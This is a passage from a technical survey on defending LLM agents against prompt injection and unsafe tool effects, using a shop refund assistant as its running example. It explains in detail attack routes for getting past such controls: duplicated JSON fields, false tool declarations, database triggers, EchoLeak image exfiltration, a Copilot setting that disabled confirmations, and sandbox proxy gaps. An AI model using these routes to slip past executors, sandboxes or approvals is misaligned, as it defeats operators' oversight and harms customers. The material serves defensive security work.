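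The guarantee also requires that a running tool receive nothing from the agent except the call's arguments, which are fixed when the call starts. Otherwise the agent could change something between the check and the action. Suppose the agent asks the executor to copy a customer note from a file. The executor reads the file and confirms that the note has fewer than 300 characters, but the agent replaces the file before the executor copies it.

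Testing can't show that no other route exists. The shop can reduce the risk by giving the executor the only database account that may write to customer records, so that a forgotten tool would lack write permission. This wouldn't prevent changes made through the staff website, which needs its own account, so the shop would also have to block the assistant's access to that site. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor where the host computer handles input and output, and runs it on every event in both directions. A monitor there should also catch traffic from tools added later.

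### A correct executor

An executor can contain a bug even if each of its parts looks right. Model proposals often arrive as JSON text, which can contain the same field twice. Some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. Suppose the shop's checking code keeps the first and its database code keeps the last. An attacker gets the model to send a proposal with the value "gold" that contains the field `variable` twice, first set to `customer_note` and then to `customer_tier`. The checking code approves "gold" as a short note, and the database code then changes the customer's tier to gold. The shop can prevent this by parsing the text once and passing the checked result to the database code.

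The same kind of fault can occur when several programs handle a request in turn. In an example from Zheng and Yang, a gateway approves a payment to a merchant's nickname, and a second program replaces the nickname with a bank account number. If an attacker controls the second program, the money goes to the attacker, even though the gateway checked the payment correctly. A digital signature from the second program doesn't help, because it shows who produced the account number, not whether the number is right. Zheng and Yang's system therefore requires signed evidence from a trusted directory that the account belongs to that merchant.

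Zheng and Yang's complete system let no harmful effect through in 2,560 simulated attacks, while the strongest incomplete version failed in 65.6% of them. They built the attacks from their own list of 32 kinds of fault. The comparison is good evidence that leaving out a check matters, but it can't show how the system would handle faults outside that list.

A logical error can also make an executor too permissive. If it approves any tool call unless one of the tool's declared effects breaks a rule, a tool that declares no effects will always pass. The Airlock avoids a similar problem by refusing a call unless there is proof that the tool's description allows at least one outcome for it.

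Executors are usually small enough for programmers to prove that they work, which nobody can do for a large language model. *Agenra* (2026) does this for the part of its system that authorises tool calls, which is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. This part deducts quotas and approvals before a tool runs. However, the guarantee still depends on the Python code that translates calls and passes them to the Lean core, as well as on the declarations, the judgements of the system's scanners and the behaviour of outside tools. The proofs don't cover the Python code, so a bug like the duplicated field could occur there.

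### False declarations

The refund tool also promotes customers, an effect its developer mistakenly left out of the declaration. When tools come from outside suppliers, a declaration can also be deliberately false.

Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, lets suppliers label a tool as read-only or destructive. If a supplier leaves these labels out, the application should assume that the tool can make destructive changes. But under the standard, every label is only a hint that may not describe what the tool really does, and applications must not trust it unless they trust the server that provides the tool.

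Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, study how false declarations affect Risk-Aware Causal Gating, a gate they designed earlier. Each tool's declaration lists what must be true before the tool runs, what the tool changes, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. The gate uses these declarations to find the lowest-scoring sequence of tools that achieves the user's goal, where risky tools that nobody has authorised add a penalty to the score. It then gives the model only the next tool in the sequence. If a user wants a summary of an email, the model is never given the tool for sending email, so a prompt injection can't make the model call it.

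The gate's only information about the tools comes from their declarations. An attacker who can edit a declaration can make a dangerous tool look like the quickest way to finish the task, and the gate will show that tool to the model. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the model that the tool is safe.

False effects were more dangerous than false risk labels. When Iyer and Suresh Babu falsified both what a tool needed and what it changed, the attack succeeded against every target. Falsifying only the risk label succeeded a quarter of the time, because the gate first checks whether the task needs the tool. Increasing the penalty for risk didn't stop the attack at any setting they tried.

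#### ContractGuard's three defences

To protect the gate, Iyer and Suresh Babu built ContractGuard, which checks the declarations before the gate reads them. It has three defences:

- **Signed origin.** Each declaration names its signer. If ContractGuard doesn't trust the signer, it uses a trusted reference copy of the declaration instead, or removes the tool if there is no such copy.
- **Comparison with the reference.** A trusted signer can still sign a declaration that is too broad. ContractGuard compares the fields that the gate uses with those in the reference copy and restores any that differ.
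- **Dropping undeclared effects.** A tool can have a correct declaration and behave differently when it runs. ContractGuard compares the tool's output with its declared effects and keeps any undeclared effect out of the state that the gate reads.

The researchers tested these on a symbolic benchmark, a simulation in which the state is a set of named facts and tools only add facts to it. It has 100 tools, eight of which are high-risk targets for the attacker. A simple program plays the part of the model and obeys every injected instruction if it can see the tool. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded as they added one defence at a time:

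| Attack | No defence | Signed origin | Plus reference | Plus run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False declaration from an untrusted signer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Overly broad declaration from a trusted signer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correct declaration, but the tool behaves differently | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A program also searched every combination of changes an attacker could make in the simulation, 256 for each target. No combination worked against all three defences, but with fewer defences the search found a successful attack on seven of the eight targets. In the eighth case, the task already authorised the risky tool, so an attacker had nothing to gain. The search also exposed a gap in an earlier version of ContractGuard, which didn't detect when an attacker kept a trusted signature but deleted the authorisation a tool required.

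Finally, the researchers replaced the obedient program with six hosted models: Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Amazon's Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite, and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran 24 trials per attack on each model, with and without the defences. Without them, false declarations succeeded every time and tools that behaved differently succeeded 88% of the time. With all three defences, neither attack succeeded. The results were identical for all six models.

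The experiment's design helps explain this agreement. The gate shows one tool at a time, so a model that tries to make progress has little else to call. When the defences are on, they hide the dangerous tool, so no model can call it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the gate than about how well these models resist attacks.

In the simulation, ContractGuard didn't block any honest tools or reduce task success, but the simulation doesn't measure the delay that the checks would add in practice. The guarantee also depends on the reference copies. If an attacker can edit those, ContractGuard will replace correct declarations with the attacker's versions. Still, the developer can secure one signed registry more easily than declarations from many suppliers.

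### Dropping an effect that has already happened

ContractGuard's third defence drops undeclared effects after a tool has run. In the simulation, this undoes them completely, because a tool can only add facts to the state. A real tool might already have sent an email or moved money, and Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that this defence doesn't reverse such an action. Dropping the effect only prevents the tool's output from unlocking other tools later.

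Dropping an undeclared effect can make the stored state less accurate. Suppose a tool that should only look up an order also refunds the customer 42 dollars and reports the refund in its output. If the executor drops this undeclared change from the case record, the record still shows a refund of zero, and the assistant may refund the customer again. A safer executor would record the refund as an incident and stop further refunds until a person has looked at the case.

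It is better to check an effect before it leaves the system. *Kairos* applies file changes to a copy that only the agent can see, and holds outgoing requests until the system approves them. If the system refuses, it discards the changed copy or the held request. The agent can keep working while it waits, but may have to throw away some of that work. A held request gets no reply, so an agent that needs the reply to continue still has to wait for approval.

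Ciliberto and colleagues handle payments by writing the record first. Before their payment tool contacts the provider, it reserves the full amount in the ledger, including any fees. It then requests something with a fixed spending limit, such as a single-use virtual card. Write $a_j$ for the amount charged to card $j$, $u_j$ for the card's limit and $r_j$ for the amount reserved in the ledger. If

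$$a_j \le u_j \le r_j$$

for every card, total charges can't exceed total reservations, and the Airlock only has to keep the reservations within the budget. If a payment fails, the ledger overstates spending, which is inconvenient but safe. The first inequality depends on the payment provider enforcing the limit, and no check inside the Airlock can make it do so.

### Aliases and triggers

The fourth premise can fail even if the executor writes only to declared variables. Suppose the shop's database has a trigger, which is code that runs automatically when a record changes. Every time a case closes, the trigger adds one to `times_closed`. When this number reaches ten, the trigger promotes the customer to gold as an apology for the trouble. The declaration lets the model set `case_status` to open or closed, so an attacker can get the model to close and reopen the same case until the customer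 becomes gold. Every proposal is valid, and the executor never writes to `customer_tier`.

The developer has to follow these connections to find everything the model can change. For each variable $y$, let $T(y)$ be the set of variables that triggers can update when $y$ changes. The effective write set $W^*$ is the smallest set that contains $W$ and, for every variable $y$ in it, everything in $T(y)$. The frame property holds only for variables outside $W^*$. In this example, the declaration lists three variables, but $W^*$ has five, because `case_status` affects `times_closed`, which affects `customer_tier`.

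The executor can also look for such changes at run time. Most databases can make a group of changes provisionally and undo them. The executor could apply the proposal this way, let the triggers run, and compare every variable outside the declared write set with its old value. If any had changed, it would undo the whole proposal. In the shop, this would stop the attack the first time the case closed, when `times_closed` rose to one, but it would also stop legitimate closures until the developer declared that variable. The method doesn't work for a trigger that sends an email.

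Aliases cause a similar problem in Nightjar, the system by Cheng and colleagues that lets a prompt use a Python program's variables. In one of their programs, the prompt lists `graph`, a record of citations between papers, as readable and only `response` as assignable. A user asks the program to record that paper 5 cites paper 14. The model adds the citation to the existing graph, so the program's data changes even though `graph` is not assignable.

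In Nightjar's specification, the request `Assign` can use only the listed variable names, but another request, `Set`, changes an object through a reference to it and has no such restriction. This is deliberate and makes Nightjar convenient to use. For the frame property to hold, though, the executor would have to give the model copies of readable objects, or count everything the model can reach through them as part of the write set.

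### Effects that can run any code

An accurate declaration can still protect nothing. Suppose the shop adds an effect that lets the model run any Python program with full access to the shop's database. An accurate declaration would then have to list every variable in the database. The frame property would still be true, but it would have no variables left to protect. Letting the model write to a text variable causes much the same problem if another program later runs the text as code.

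Nightjar shows why developers may still accept such a general effect. Its specification limits both `Lookup` and `Assign` requests to listed variables, but the paper describes weaker checks in the working system. Nightjar returns an error when the model tries to look up a variable that isn't on the readable list. It also checks that every variable the prompt should have assigned has a value at the end. The paper doesn't describe a check that refuses assignments to other variables, although the code may contain one.

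In the faster version, which runs Python code, the model can update the graph and write its response in one block. It could also assign any other variable that the block can access. Nightjar's safety mechanisms are incomplete, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that future work on them explore restricted versions of Python.

On their 25 test programs, they also tried GPT-4.1 and code written by hand. These are the average pass rates:

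| Version | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nightjar with the plain requests | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Nightjar with Python | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Code written by hand | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The difference between the first two rows can't be attributed solely to restricting what a model can change, because the plain version also lacks Python features that several tasks require and makes the model do all calculations itself. On the tasks that don't need those Python features, the difference falls from 25 to 19 percentage points for Sonnet 4 and from 17 to 6 for GPT-4.1.

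Some of the remaining difference comes from calculation. Another version keeps the plain requests but adds a Python calculator that can't see or change the program's variables. On the same smaller set of tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 0.69 with the plain requests, 0.76 with the isolated calculator and 0.88 with full Python. GPT-4.1 scored 0.70, 0.72 and 0.76, but these differences are too small to support much of a conclusion, given the variation between runs. A developer could therefore offer a calculator without giving the model a general way to change state.

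The handwritten programs are the closest to typed effects, because the model returns structured output and ordinary code determines how it is used. They scored 4 to 7 points lower than Nightjar with Python on the full set of tasks, but ran about three times as fast with Sonnet 4. Their main disadvantage is that they take more work to write, averaging 42 lines of code compared with 25.

Both models date from spring 2025. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Python helped partly because it is more familiar to models than Nightjar's own requests. Newer models may handle unfamiliar requests better, so the differences could be smaller today.

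## Harm done through permitted changes

If all five premises hold, an attacker who controls everything the refund assistant's model writes can't change `customer_tier`, but can set the other three variables to any value the declaration allows.

### A permitted value that is wrong

A customer whose parcel arrived on time could get the model to set `refund_amount` to 10,000. The executor accepts the value because it is permitted, and the shop pays 100 dollars that it doesn't owe.

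The attacker may not need to give the model an instruction. *SPA* (2026), which describes a defence for agents that keep data between requests, explains that an agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still pay into a bank account the attacker chose, for example because the account number came from a document the attacker wrote. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) gives a similar example where hostile text makes an agent send a refund to the attacker's account. The refund assistant avoids this redirection because its declaration has no variable for the destination.

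Some of these attacks would work even on a model that never obeyed an outsider. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, uses such a model as a baseline. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the email says to pay Mallory instead. Dongol doesn't count this as a hijacking, because the attacker could have put Mallory's name in the invoice's payee field, and an agent with the baseline model would have paid her too. An email that adds a second payment of 1,000 pounds does count, because no invoice would make that agent pay twice. Better resistance to prompt injection therefore wouldn't prevent payments to the wrong payee. To prevent them, the developer has to change the task or its rules, for example by allowing payments only to known billers.

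The shop can narrow its types in the same way. The executor could look up the order and refuse any refund above its price, which would cut the maximum loss on a 42-dollar parcel from 100 dollars to 42. It could also require the courier's record to show that the parcel is missing. But if a customer writes that a vase arrived broken, the shop may have no record to check the claim against, and a narrower type only limits how much the shop can lose if the claim is false.

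### Repetition and budgets

If the shop had an effect that adds at most 10 loyalty points, an attacker who triggered it 1,000 times could gain 10,000 points. An effect that sets a value instead of adding to it avoids this, but a customer who opens 50 cases can still collect 50 refunds of 100 dollars.

A list of allowed values doesn't stop an agent from repeating a permitted action. Dongol models a banking task from AgentDojo in which a bill tells the agent to pay the attacker as well. Restricting payments to the user's known billers blocks that payment, but an injection can still make the agent pay a known biller twice.

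The usual remedy is a cumulative budget, which the executor enforces like the shared spending limit in Sterling's example. With a limit of 100 points per customer per month, 1,000 attempts still add only 100 points. The running total must stay outside the write set, and the developer must choose carefully when it resets, because a budget that resets each session would have the same weakness as the resort credit in Salesforce's tutorial. Limiting the number of messages is too weak, since Lakera's testers triggered many flows with one message.

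Some systems budget the cost of running the agent. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which studies attacks that run up an operator's bill, tests total limits of 10, 15 or 30 tool calls and cost limits of 5, 10 or 50 cents. The cost limit stops later calls, but not the call that exceeds it. *Agent libOS* (2026) avoids this problem for resources such as tokens. It reserves the maximum in advance, much as the Airlock does with payments, then replaces that figure with the amount used.

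A budget limits how much an attacker can do, but not who uses it. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent may make a single call, and an injection uses it up before the agent can send its own reply. Similarly, if the shop set one daily refund budget for all customers, an attacker could exhaust it and leave nothing for people whose parcels really were lost. Separate budgets for each customer would prevent this, unless the attacker can open many accounts.

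### Code that acts on a variable

If the shop's nightly program pays the recorded refund on every closed case, an attacker who gets the model to set the refund to 100 dollars and the status to closed will receive the money before an employee looks at the case.

Dongol also models a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode, where one setting could turn off every confirmation. The agent asked the user before running a terminal command, but it could edit project files without asking, including the one that held this setting. An instruction hidden in a source file made the agent change the setting and then run a command. The maker has since changed the editor so that the agent asks before editing the project's settings files, and the user has to turn on automatic approval in the chat window.

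The shop's developer can find such problems by searching for all the code that reads a variable the model can set, and then make that code check the facts itself. The nightly program, for example, could pay only the refunds that match a courier's report. The search goes out of date if somebody later writes a program that reads the case status without knowing that a model sets it.

### How much information a write can carry

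Information theory offers a way to measure the room that a type leaves for an attacker. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, uses the standard result that a noiseless channel with $M$ distinguishable outputs carries at most $\log_2 M$ bits per use. Each write to a state variable is such a channel, and $M$ is the number of values that the type allows:

| Variable | Allowed values | Bits per write |
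|---|---|---|
| `case_status` | 3 | about 1.6 |
| `refund_amount` | 10,001 | about 13.3 |
| `customer_note` | $95^{300}$ | about 1,970 |

The last row assumes a note of exactly 300 characters, each of which can be any of the 95 printable characters in basic English text. Each character then carries about 6.6 bits ($\log_2 95$).

Refusals can carry information too. If an attacker can see whether the executor refused a change, a write to `case_status` has four possible outcomes instead of three, and its limit rises to 2 bits. Metere's formula for tool calls includes refusals and gives at most $\log_2(|D|+1)$ bits per call, where $D$ is the set of capabilities the agent has declared. That formula counts only which capability a call uses. If the arguments also get through, they must be counted too, since a single permitted call that writes a note can carry 1,970 bits.

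These numbers are most useful for estimating leaks. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits. If the model has seen one, a single note could leak all of it to an attacker who can read the case record. Leaking it would take at least 4 writes through refund amounts, or 34 through case statuses. A budget of ten status changes per case would therefore limit a leak through the status to about 16 bits. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a defence for multi-model systems, has a gate that can pass on no more information than one choice among three statuses.

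Harm depends on what the bits control as well as how many there are. The setting that disabled Copilot's confirmations needed only one bit. Dongol gives another example, using Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect accounts with prompts. Each prompt contains a secret access code, and a model decides whether a visitor's input should open the account. The 18-character input "[correct password]" opened 43 accounts with 36 different codes. Dongol placed an invented private record behind each of these accounts and replayed the model's recorded answers, and that one input released all 43 records. Each yes-or-no answer carried at most one bit. Dongol chose these accounts because the input worked on them, so the result doesn't show how common the weakness is.

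An ordinary program can fix this by comparing the input with the code. In Dongol's similar repair for a support desk, the model only picks out the credential in a customer's email, and a program decides whether it is correct. The refund assistant could work the same way, with the model reporting the reason for the complaint and a program calculating the refund wherever the shop's records allow it.

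### Replacing text with restricted types

A text field gives an attacker far more room than a number or a status, and a later model may read the text as an instruction. The public web form used to attack Agentforce had a description field that accepted 42,000 characters, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. The shop's limit of 300 characters leaves much less room, but 18 were enough for an attack in Tensor Trust, so a length limit isn't a reliable defence.

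It is safer not to pass text between models. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent in two. A quarantined agent reads untrusted text, and only a privileged agent, which never sees that text, can choose the system's actions. The quarantined agent can send the privileged one only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed set of options. The researchers also keep lists of these values short, because an attacker might otherwise spell out a message in them.

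They built three agents this way:

- **Shopping.** The quarantined agent turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
- **Scheduling.** The quarantined agent reads emails from the other person and returns a list of suggested time slots. The privileged agent compares them with the user's calendar.
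- **Bug fixing.** The quarantined agent reads a bug report and returns a category, the likely size of the fix, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code.

Jacob and colleagues compared each design with an ordinary agent:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks succeeded, ordinary | Attacks succeeded, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
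| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not reduce performance in the first two cases, where a few numbers or time slots contain nearly everything the privileged agent needs. Bug reports often explain the problem in ways that a category and some line numbers can't capture, and Jacob and colleagues give this as the reason for the drop from 68.3% to 45.0%. The drop occurred even though a separate planner wrote three possible plans from the restricted data and a clean copy of the code, and a judge that had seen the bug report chose one by returning only its number.

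The types block instructions but not false information. An attacker could persuade the quarantined agent to return the wrong line numbers, and the privileged agent would then waste effort on code that has no bug. A seller could post enough fake reviews to shift the median score. The researchers acknowledge this limit and treat such deception as separate from prompt injection.

The shop could replace `customer_note` with a choice of four reasons, such as missing, damaged, wrong item and other. This would reduce the field's capacity from 1,970 bits to 2, but employees would lose details they may need. The shop could instead keep the note for employees and never show it to a model. The scheduling agent does something similar with a meeting's description, which goes into the user's calendar without the privileged agent reading it.

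### Stored text that a later model has to read

Some agents need their stored text, for example to remember what a customer prefers. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey 435 works on agents with lasting state and propose storing each item as a typed record with eight fields:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Value | The stored content |
| Authority | What permits the record to influence an action |
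| Scope | Which users, tasks and tools may use it |
| Mutability | Whether and how it may change |
| Provenance | The sources and processing steps it came from |
| Recoverability | Links to the decisions it influenced |
| Kind | Evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment |
| Time | When it entered the store |

Under this scheme, "Parcel reported missing" would count as evidence that comes from a customer and applies to one case. If the customer's text said "always approve refunds for this account", it would still be evidence, and the executor could refuse to treat it as a policy. New records stay in quarantine until their authority and source have been checked, and the agent may use only those that pass. Few existing systems go this far. By the survey's count, 87 of the 435 works deal with validating records, and only 27 offer a way to roll back a bad one.

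Even a simple distinction between claims and facts may help. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a memory store that records third-party statements as claims. In 42 trials with 14 probes, the system never asserted the planted content as fact.

The record of who wrote a value has to survive later processing. Many agents use a model to summarize their memories, and *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this step can erase the source. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to resume a certain workflow in future. The summary might then describe that workflow as the user's own, and the agent may later carry it out as if the user had authorized it. When the model Qwen2.5-14B wrote the summaries, such attacks succeeded in 93% of a set of synthetic cases. A content filter cut the success rate to 20%, but it also blocked half of the legitimate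 actions and made no difference to attacks designed to be less obvious.

Xu and colleagues propose that the platform, not the model, should keep the labels, and that a memory should have no more authority than its least trusted source. The agent can then use a memory from a web page to look something up, but not to authorise a purchase. With correct labels, no unauthorised high-risk action got through in their tests. The defence fails if an attacker can forge the labels or the platform assigns them wrongly.

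Labels also help clean up after an attack. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test of seven ways to recover from 30 poisoned memories, scored so that doing nothing and deleting everything both get zero. Deleting every memory from an untrusted source scored best, at 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the poisoned memories mostly read like plausible facts.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the quarantine stricter. The main agent sees an untrusted memory only as an opaque handle, a reference it can pass around but not read. A person or a checking model must confirm the exact text before the content is released. The paper gives computer-checked proofs that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or confirmed for that tool. Here, "trusted" describes where a value came from and who approved it, so a confirmed value can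 still be false. The agent can also reuse a confirmation. If a user confirms an account number for a $20 payment, the agent can later use that number with the same tool to pay $2,000, unless another rule limits the amount.

### Checks and approval before dangerous effects

Dongol's comparison of two kinds of human approval shows why the wording of an approval request matters. If the user approves the next use of a tool, an injection can make the agent use that approval for a different call. An injection cannot exploit an approval that covers only one exact call, with all its arguments.

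*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, warns that asking users to approve every request doesn't scale, and that a chain of redirects can hide a request's final destination. The shop could require an employee's approval only for refunds above 20 dollars, and show the employee the order and the courier's record rather than the model's summary. An attacker might then ask for many refunds of 19.99 dollars, so the shop would still need a budget for smaller refunds.

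A compiler can make sure that programmers don't forget such checks. *LLMEffect* (Sen, 2026) outlines a type system for programs that call language models. It labels sensitive data that goes into a model call and tracks whether the program has checked the model's output. The type system would reject a program that passed unchecked output to a dangerous operation such as a database query or a shell command, but the programmer would still have to write a good check. It also sets separate limits on useful steps and on attempts to recover from errors, so that an agent can't keep retrying forever. LLMEffect is still a design, with a Python version planned.

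### Text that no declaration governs

The executor doesn't check the refund assistant's replies to customers, so a reply can promise 80 dollars when the record says 42.

The role-playing game by Huang and colleagues has the same gap. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger moved between the left and right hands. The stored world had no field for the finger, so the model had to invent the detail each time.

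Checking only the agent's final reply isn't enough to catch an attack. In 95% of the successful attacks in *Silent Egress*, that reply looked harmless because the leak happened in the agent's tool calls. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* reports that form fields filled in by a model can leak hidden text even when every chat reply is a template.

A reply can also have effects if the software that displays it does more than show text. In the EchoLeak attack, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put a user's private data into the web address of an image in its answer. When the user's software fetched the image, it sent the data to the attacker. Dongol notes that the agent normally places images in its answers, so a rule about which kinds of effect it may have wouldn't flag this one. Displaying replies as plain text would stop data from leaking this way, but it would also remove legitimate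 images.

For facts the system already stores, the developer can insert the values with code, so the reply always gives the recorded refund. Huang and colleagues suggest adding more fields to the stored world or checking the narration for consistency. A new field for the finger would show the model the correct hand on every turn, but the model could still write the wrong one. Checking the narration usually takes another model to compare free prose with the record, and that model can also make mistakes.

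## How declared effects compare with sandboxes

A declaration limits what a model's output can change through the executor, while a sandbox limits what a running program can reach. Sandboxes are useful for coding agents because a single command can start any other program on the machine.

### What a sandbox enforces

A program opens files and network connections through system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox makes the kernel block some of these calls. The limits also cover any program that a permitted command starts, because that program's system calls go to the same kernel.

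Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional sandbox for shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read almost everything on the computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user blocks them. All its network traffic must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination's name against a list of allowed names. The list starts empty, and when a command tries to reach a new name, Claude Code asks the user or has a second model review it.

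File limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a command could send the user's private keys to an attacker. Without file limits, it could edit a file such as `~/.zshrc`, which runs automatically when the user opens a terminal, and so run code outside the sandbox. NVIDIA also considers it mandatory to stop an agent from changing its configuration files, even if they are inside the project folder or the user approves the change. These files can contain commands that the agent's software runs without a sandbox.

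A program that exploits a bug in the kernel can escape the limits the kernel enforces. NVIDIA therefore recommends a virtual machine or something similar, which gives the sandbox its own kernel. An attacker would then need a second exploit to reach the host machine.

Claude Code's sandbox has several gaps. It covers only shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tool and any tool servers on the user's machine run outside it. To cover those too, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a sandbox, container or virtual machine. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually with the user's approval, unless the user has turned this option off. The sandbox's network proxy relies on the destination name the program supplies and by default doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to reach a server that isn't on the allowed list by naming one that is. A program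 can also send stolen data to an allowed site such as github.com.

### Files and connections, or variables

Suppose the shop keeps each customer's case in a file that contains the status, the refund, the note and the customer's tier. A sandbox can allow or refuse writes to this file, but the kernel doesn't distinguish between the fields in it, so any program that can change the refund can also change the tier. The same problem arises with a database, because both changes go through one connection.

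If the shop stored each variable in a separate file, file permissions would enforce the write set, but they couldn't limit a refund to 100 dollars.

The executor can enforce that limit, but only on the proposals it receives. If a program opens the case file directly, the executor has no say in what happens, while a sandbox around the program still applies. The two mechanisms therefore stop different things:

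| Case | Declaration | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The model records a false but permitted refund | Allows it | Allows it |
| A program exploits its interpreter | No protection | Still limits files and connections |
| A tool does more than its description says | Protects only variables that the executor alone can write | Blocks forbidden files and connections |
| A coding task needs unpredictable changes | Blocks useful work or protects very little | Keeps the changes inside the project |

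Neither declared effects nor a sandbox prevents the model from recording a false value that is otherwise permitted. For example, the model could record a 100-dollar refund for a parcel that arrived, because the amount is in range and the file is writable. NVIDIA's guidance leaves the user to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output.

Suppose an agent writes a program in a language whose types rule out file access, but a bug in the interpreter lets the program run machine code. The type checker's guarantee no longer holds, but a sandbox around the interpreter still restricts the program. If the executor runs in the same process, though, the program can take the executor's database password and use the connection that the sandbox has to leave open for the executor. Neither the types nor the sandbox then protects the customer's tier. An executor that accepts only data avoids most of this danger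 because it never runs code that the model wrote.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes text to a file. The tool also sends the length of the text to a metrics service, which its description doesn't mention. A sandbox around the tool blocks this if the service isn't on the list of permitted destinations. A sandbox wouldn't stop the refund tool from promoting customers to gold, because the promotion goes to the same database as the refund. The shop can prevent that by having the executor write the refund instead of the tool. A sandbox on the user's machine also can't confine a tool that runs on a supplier's server.

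If a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, nobody knows beforehand which files will have to change. A declaration that lists three files may block the correct fix, and one that lists the whole project protects little. A sandbox suits this task better because it lets the agent change anything in the project and nothing elsewhere. Neither mechanism prevents bad edits to the project's code, and that code may later run with the developer's full permissions, so somebody still has to review the changes.

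### Staging and rollback

That review is easier before the changes take effect. Staging means collecting a program's changes in a separate place and applying them later. Rollback means returning to the earlier state, and if the changes are still staged, this only requires discarding them.

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes `try`, a Linux command that keeps any program's file changes separate from the computer's real files. The command places an empty layer over the real files. When the program changes a file, the new version goes into this layer. When it deletes a file, a marker in the layer hides the original. The program reads from the layer first and from the real files if the layer has no entry, so it runs as if it had changed the real files.

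In one example, a language model writes a script meant to clean up its own folder. Because of a mistake in how the script finds that folder, it can delete every file the user can change. When the user runs it under `try`, they see a list of deletions that includes `/home` and `/etc` before any are applied, and can accept all the changes, none or only those to certain paths. Choosing paths works somewhat like declaring a write set, except that the user can choose after seeing what the program did, which makes it useful for open-ended tasks.

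Keeping some changes and rejecting others can leave the files inconsistent, for example if a user keeps a new file but rejects the folder it belongs in. This is the same problem as committing a debit without its matching credit.

Lamprou and colleagues tested `try` on 25 workloads and found the same output and file changes as without it. Scripts from a language model took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long with `try`. Most of the added time is fixed setup, so even a command that does almost nothing took 165 milliseconds. The slowdown was much larger for programs with their own preview mode. Previewing a `patch` command took 83 times as long with `try` as with `patch`'s own preview, because `try` does the real work and then discards it. These previews still averaged 0.26 seconds with `try`.

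`try` guards against accidents. Lamprou and colleagues exclude from its scope hostile programs that know about `try` and attempt to bypass it. A program under `try` can still read files and use the network unless the user forbids it. Their draft describes a version of the JavaScript package eslint-scope whose installation script read login tokens and sent them over the network. If a user ran that installation under `try` and then discarded the changes, the attacker would still have the tokens. To prevent this, the user would have had to hide the token file or disable the network before the script started.

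### Why nobody can roll back a sent message

Rollback works for a staged file because the system still controls the only altered copy. Once a message is sent, the recipient has a copy, and a person or program may already have acted on it. The sender can ask for a cancellation or send a correction, but either is a new action that may fail. If the refund assistant emails a customer that 80 dollars is on its way, restoring the case record doesn't change what the customer has read.

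The system therefore has to check a message before sending it. It can't always wait until the task is finished, because the program may need the reply to continue. Suppose a command books a courier online and then saves the booking number to a file. The system has to send the booking request before it knows whether the file change is acceptable. If it rejects that change, it can discard the file, but the courier is still booked.

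Adam and colleagues suggest, as future work, treating all the tool calls that follow from one user request as a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. Such a transaction could wait until the end to send any messages that need no reply. Messages that do need a reply would have to be cancellable, as they are with a courier service that accepts cancellations.

### Inferring what a command did

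Staging shows which files an agent changed, but not whether the changes are dangerous. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) combines staging with rules about the flow of information. It runs each of the agent's commands on a staged copy of the files and records the system calls. It translates these into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks the actions against a policy. A proxy holds each outgoing request until the policy allows it. If the policy refuses an action, Tether discards the staged changes.

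In the paper's example, the file `servers.csv` is sensitive and `report.txt` is public. The agent uploads `report.txt`, copies `servers.csv` over it, and then uploads `report.txt` again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second.

It does this with labels. Write $\sigma(f)$ for the label of file $f$, where Public is less strict than Sensitive. Leaving aside the labels that folders can have, copying $f$ to $g$ gives

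$$\sigma'(g) = \sigma(f),$$

so the report becomes Sensitive after the copy. The policy allows an upload only from a Public file. Tether also keeps a label $T$ for everything the agent has read. When the agent reads $f$, and when it later writes to $g$ from what it remembers, the labels become

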